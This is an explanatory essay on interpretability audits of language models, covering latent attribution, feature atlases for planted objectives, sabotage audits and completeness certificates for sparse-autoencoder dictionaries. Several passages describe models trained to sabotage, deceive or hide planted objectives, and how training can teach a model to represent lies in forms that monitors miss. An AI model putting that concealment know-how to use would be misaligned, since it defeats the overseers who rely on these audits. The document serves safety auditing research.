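Even when auditors have examples of a behaviour, they can test only a few latents by steering, because each test means generating and grading many answers. OpenAI researchers previously chose which latents to test by comparing a model before and after the training that caused a problem, and picking those whose activity had changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that this can miss the cause, because the latents that change most in training are not necessarily those that most affect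 the behaviour.

They propose ranking latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to an answer. For latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, it is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the activation, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction. $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which measures how small changes in the activation change the loss. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, so a latent scores highly if its direction is unusually strong in the activation and strengthening it makes the answer more likely.

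Suppose latent A is 5 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.01, while latent B is 0.5 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.8. A ranks first by change in activity, but B ranks first by attribution, with 0.4 to A's 0.05.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate each latent's effect for pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and average the differences. This requires only one model and avoids a separate run for each latent in a dictionary that typically has two million. The estimate is poor when a latent's effect changes sharply with its strength, so they check the top 100 latents by steering.

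The method was tried on two models. OpenAI had trained one to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned more broadly. The other sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that changed the behaviour than the top 100 by activity, and their average effect was larger.

The same latent came first for both models. It activated most strongly on political argument, and steering with it produced provocative, aggressive answers. Someone looking for bad medical advice would not have flagged it from that description.

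Attribution can also help with silent latents. The formula uses the latent's direction but not the encoder, so a latent can score highly even if it never fires. But the method ranks only directions already in the dictionary, and it requires examples of the behaviour. It is therefore better for explaining a known problem than for showing that a model has no problems.

### Looking for what other models lack

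A planted behaviour should stand out more when an auditor compares the model with others that lack it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) trains one dictionary on the combined activations of four open models. It uses that dictionary's latents to reconstruct a fifth model's activations as well as possible, then trains a second dictionary on the remainder, which should contain anything specific to the fifth model.

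Researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models of about seven billion parameters. In all six runs, the latent that best distinguished transcripts with the objective from those without it was about the planted objective. On Mistral, the best related latent ranked 12th in an ordinary dictionary and ninth in a dictionary shared by two models.

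The ordinary dictionary did have a related latent, and anyone who read the top 20 would have seen it. The new method mainly makes the latent easier to flag. The ranking also relied on transcripts in which the model openly displayed the objective. An auditor could have read those transcripts directly, and one of the activating passages names the dessert.

Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions reduced the planted behaviours from 100% of answers to none, though it could also make answers generic. The comparison won't reveal a behaviour that all the reference models share, because that behaviour counts as normal.

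### Audits of released models

Developers use some of these methods on models they intend to release. Anthropic used its investigating agent, whose tools include interpretability methods, in real audits. But the findings Anthropic describes in the Claude 4 system card came from a different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations. That agent had found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

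The analyses for Claude Mythos Preview used feature dictionaries, with the caveat that these may be too small, but the caveat includes no measurement of how much the dictionaries might miss.

Anthropic has also tested its audit process as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company without teaching them to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This result is reassuring about open sabotage, but auditors need latents most when a model hides what it is doing.

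### From planted to unplanned behaviour

Success on a planted behaviour shows that auditors can find that kind of behaviour when it is planted in that way, and even small changes in how it is planted can matter. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. If results vary this much between planted behaviours, the success rate on one set is a poor estimate for behaviours that nobody planted.

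Unplanned behaviours may well be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow subject changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which could make planted behaviours unusually visible. Each planted behaviour also has a short description written before training began. A behaviour that emerged gradually might instead consist of many small habits that share no latent.

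The public dictionaries in AuditBench and the replication were trained on Llama before anyone planted behaviours in it. A developer can instead train a dictionary on the finished model. That dictionary could learn the features behind an unplanned behaviour, provided that the training text activates them.

There is little direct evidence on unplanned behaviours. Wu and Che found one possible case in an unaltered Qwen model, where the leftover dictionary contained a cluster of latents about emergency powers and restrictions on the media. On the prompts they chose, suppressing this cluster reduced the share of answers that framed social issues in terms of law and order from 100% to 42%. They had no known answer to compare with, so they can't say what else the dictionary missed.

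In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted in the language models, and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. Someone had already noticed the behaviours being explained, and finding one that nobody has noticed is probably harder.

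## What a completeness certificate could contain

No current method can show that a dictionary detects every safety-relevant feature in a language model. A developer could certify a narrower claim about a specified model, set of layers, range of inputs and list of features. The strongest certificate that present methods allow would combine a statement of scope, a list of safety concepts, coverage figures for that list, an alarm for high reconstruction error and a blind test with planted features.

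### Scope, concepts and coverage

The developer would identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes. This would help prevent evidence about one version from being used to certify another. That is a real risk, since Anthropic's dictionary analyses for Claude Mythos Preview used early versions of the model. The developer would also name the layers that have dictionaries and describe the inputs, for example English conversations without access to tools. With that scope, the certificate would not cover other layers, or the same model when it answers in Hindi or runs code on its own.

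The developer should publish the list of concepts before anyone searches the dictionary for them, because otherwise it could drop the ones it fails to find. If 150 of 200 concepts have a detecting latent, coverage is 75%, but deleting 40 of the 50 failures from the list raises it to 94%. Each entry also has to be specific enough to test, such as "the assistant reports that a test passed after reading that it failed" rather than "deception". A published list rules out the possibility that nobody looked for a known danger. The dictionary could still miss dangers that nobody listed, but outsiders can see what the list omits and propose additions.

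For each concept on a list of safety-relevant concepts, the developer would report how often the best latent detects new examples and how often it fires on other text. The developer would report the same two figures for a linear probe on the raw activations. Suppose the list has 200 concepts, and latents and probes both detect 170 of them, only probes detect another 24, and neither detects the last six. The dictionary covers 85% of the list, but an auditor who also uses probes for the 24 can monitor 97%. The last six might have no direction in the layers tested, or their examples might be poor, so the developer would have to declare them undetected. These figures can rule out large gaps in coverage of the list, but only for inputs like the examples, and good examples of a model's own deception are scarce.

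The alarm goes off when the error on a token is well above its predicted size. It can keep running after release, on inputs that nobody tested. The developer would state the threshold, the rate of false alarms and who investigates them. At the rate estimated earlier, 8,000 false alarms in ten million tokens, a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 133 hours. If the alarm doesn't go off, it is less likely that a strong feature without a latent was active on the monitored tokens, but this can't rule out absorbed features or deception that no feature represents.

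### A blind test by an outside team

An outside team could test the audit procedure as a whole:

1. The team makes copies of the model, trains a hidden habit or objective into most of them, and leaves the others harmless.
2. The auditors receive the copies without knowing what the team planted, or in which ones.
3. They train dictionaries on the copies with the settings they used for the real model, and report what they find.
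4. The team counts the misses and the false alarms.

The harmless copies are necessary because auditors could otherwise avoid missing anything by flagging every model. The team should also check whether each planted feature has a latent that detects it, since auditors may find a behaviour just by talking to the model. This gives separate miss rates for the dictionaries and the audit.

Let $q$ be the true miss rate for features of the planted kind. If the $n$ planted features are independent draws, the chance of finding them all is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which a perfect score would have had only a 5% chance:

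$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the rounded value of $-\ln 0.05$. The bound rises quickly if the auditors miss even one feature.

| Planted features | Upper bound if none missed | Upper bound if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

AuditBench had 14 planted behaviours, so even a perfect score on it would have been compatible with missing almost one in five.

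The calculation fails if the features aren't independent. Suppose the team plants five variations on each of 60 ideas, and auditors who find one variation always find the other four. The test then amounts to 60 trials, so the bound is about 5%. Training 300 separate copies and their dictionaries would be very expensive. The team could plant many features in one copy, but the features might interfere with each other, and the copy would resemble the real model less.

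The test also measures the procedure rather than the dictionary the developer wants to certify, because the released model contains none of the planted features. The bound applies only to features like the planted ones. Suppose one deceptive mechanism in five differs from the planted ones, and the audit catches 30% of those and 99% of the rest, for an overall catch rate of about 85%. If the prior probability of a deceptive mechanism is 10%, an all-clear leaves a 1.6% chance that one is present, about 15 times the 0.11% calculated from the test result.

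### Hidden features and later training

Training can select for features that the dictionary misses. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a latent for lying fires. The model can reduce the penalty by lying less or by representing its lies in a form that the latent doesn't detect, and the penalty favours both changes equally. A feature that results from the second change has survived because the dictionary misses it. The outside team's planted features weren't selected this way, so more trials with such features can't show how often the dictionary misses the ones that training selects.

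A developer can cause the same problem without an explicit penalty by retraining models that fail an audit. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, an audit that caught 99 of the 100 deceptive ones left one among the 901 it cleared. If the developer retrains the 99 instead of discarding them, and this removes the mechanism from 79 but only hides it in the other 20, then 21 of the 1,000 models (2.1%) are still deceptive. The outside team could imitate this by training some planted features to evade the auditors' dictionaries. The bound would then cover that method of concealment, but not others.

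Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, invalidates the certificate even if nobody intends to hide anything. It can add a feature, change a feature's direction, or give an existing feature a new role. Fine-tuning produced the concealed behaviours in AuditBench. The old dictionary may seem to work on the new weights, since latents can misfire even when the average reconstruction is good. The developer can easily repeat the coverage measurements because it already has the examples, but the blind test used copies of the old model and would have to be rerun on copies of the new one. Thirty new trials, even with a perfect score, would support a bound of only 9.5% on the miss rate.

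### Proofs that assume the worst

A proof could give a guarantee that doesn't depend on a sample of planted features. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(l, M(\mathbf{t}))\big] \ge b$$

Here $M(\mathbf{t})$ is the model's output on input $\mathbf{t}$, $l$ is the correct answer, $f$ is the score and $b$ is the guaranteed minimum for the average score. Running the model on every possible input would give the exact average, but most models have far too many possible inputs. An account of how the model works can shorten the proof by reducing the number of inputs that must be checked individually. The proof assumes that anything the account leaves unexplained lowers the score as much as possible.

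Suppose the explained parts of a model favour the correct answer by 5 points, and two unexplained parts can each shift the result by up to 2. The correct answer still leads by at least 1 point. With a third such part it could trail by 1, so that input can't count as correct in the proof, even if the three shifts nearly always cancel. A missed feature can therefore weaken this guarantee but not make it false, which isn't true of the certificate's other parts.

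Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention layer of width 32, no multilayer perceptron (MLP), and about 8,300 parameters. The models solved the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying the number they attended to. With only about 16.8 million possible inputs, the researchers could compute each model's true accuracy and compare it with the accuracy that shorter proofs guaranteed.

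| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% (exact) |
| Separate the model's parts and check fewer inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the parts | about 2 million | 28.3% |

Some variants guaranteed almost nothing, usually because small errors add up in the worst case. For example, one pattern dominates the matrix that determines how much attention each number gets. It is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern changes the matrix very little. But the matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers approximated each of those separately and assumed the errors combined as badly as possible, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short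 explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Even the 95.3% guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers and does not identify them. A proof about deception would also need a formal definition of a deceptive answer, so that a program could compute the score.

Later work has extended the method to more kinds of network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) includes a formal proof about the MLP in models that do modular arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtains tighter bounds from shorter proofs by finding a better explanation than earlier papers. It proposes measuring how complete an explanation is by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

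*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) connects such proofs to dictionaries. A crosscoder is a dictionary with one set of latents that reconstructs activations at many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on its error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the error that arises at that layer. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 10, or a thousand times the error from one layer. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but worthless for the whole model.

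Part of $\delta_l$ comes from several latents acting on the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest latent supplied on average about 30% of a neuron's total input from latents. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but stronger penalties reduced reconstruction quality. The higher share should make short proofs easier.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 work on compact proofs, now looks for estimates instead of worst-case bounds, and derives them from a model's weights rather than from samples of its behaviour. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such methods. For a ten-parameter model that picks the smaller of two numbers, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of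 runs. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial effort has not produced the same understanding of a model with 432.

ARC's standard of understanding requires more than a valid bound, so these sizes aren't directly comparable with the 8,300 parameters of the earlier models. Either way, a language model with a billion parameters is more than 100,000 times as large. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that estimating without samples can beat sampling on wide networks, and suggests this could help with rare events. So far the result covers only networks with random weights, which have no learned features to audit.

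### Whether completeness is the right goal

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, which would include knowing all their features. Its best argument is that people have some idea of when a safeguard will fail if they know why it works, but not if they found it by trial and error, so understanding is more likely to remain useful for future models. The essay also points to progress. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A recent explanation of a similarly complex behaviour uses about half a dozen channels and neurons, although the model was trained to be easy to interpret.

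One commenter on the essay replied that to answer even a single question about a model with certainty, one must show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. That requires understanding the whole model in detail, which the commenter considers unattainable. This objection is convincing against a guarantee, but it doesn't show that partial progress is worthless.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets a lower target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025): interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. The roughly 30 million that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% of that number.

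Marks doubts that exhaustive interpretability would be much more valuable than the approximate kind, and thinks people who had counted on a complete list have reason to change their minds. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks more of it comes from distinguishing mechanisms that the available data can't separate. For example, a model might give the answer it considers correct, or the answer it expects people to consider correct. If the two answers match in every training example, looking inside the model might be the only way to tell which mechanism it uses. To do this, an auditor would need to find the relevant features, but not all the others.

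Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda mainly argues that it is extremely hard to prove a negative. Auditors may find a deceptive circuit, but to show that none exists, they would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, and nobody knows whether that is 90% or 99.99%. Models also seem to have a long tail of messy special-case rules. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the cleaner part of the model, but he isn't sure.

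Nanda thinks tests of behaviour have equally deep flaws, so he recommends using several imperfect methods together. Probes that need little compute could watch for known dangers, a language model could read the written reasoning when a probe fires, and dictionaries could help researchers investigate anything strange. How much this achieves depends on whether the methods miss different things. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive mechanisms and a dictionary audit misses 40%, together they miss 8% when their failures are independent. If the audit misses everything the tests miss, together they still miss 20%. A blind test could measure this overlap, so a certificate would be useful on Nanda's view too, as evidence about one layer of defence.

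Supporters of full understanding reply that developers will optimise against whatever signals they use, and that shallow signals will be the first to stop working. Nanda concedes that his pessimism is a forecast about research, and that large numbers of AI researchers might prove it wrong, for instance by inspecting every latent in detail.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries are most valuable for discovering concepts nobody specified in advance. They point out that the negative results come mainly from tasks that start with a known concept, such as the comparisons between latents and probes. In the successful applications, researchers use latents to find the concept. For example, they have used latents to find out which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. A latent that fires on only some of the relevant headlines can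 still suggest the right hypothesis, which the researchers can then test without the latent by labeling the headlines directly.

Peng and colleagues don't discuss completeness, but their argument implies that discovery doesn't require it. A dictionary that lacks half of a model's features can still lead to a true finding. They say dictionaries could help uncover undesirable model behaviours, among other things. This seems right, but it doesn't help an auditor who discovers nothing, because that auditor has no hypothesis to test.

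### Legal and voluntary requirements

Amodei argued in 2025 that governments shouldn't yet mandate interpretability tests, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, and Anthropic suggested rules of this kind for California. Under such rules, a developer would have to disclose whether it had measured its dictionary's coverage, but wouldn't have to measure it. Amodei also expected interpretability tests to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at the higher levels of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.
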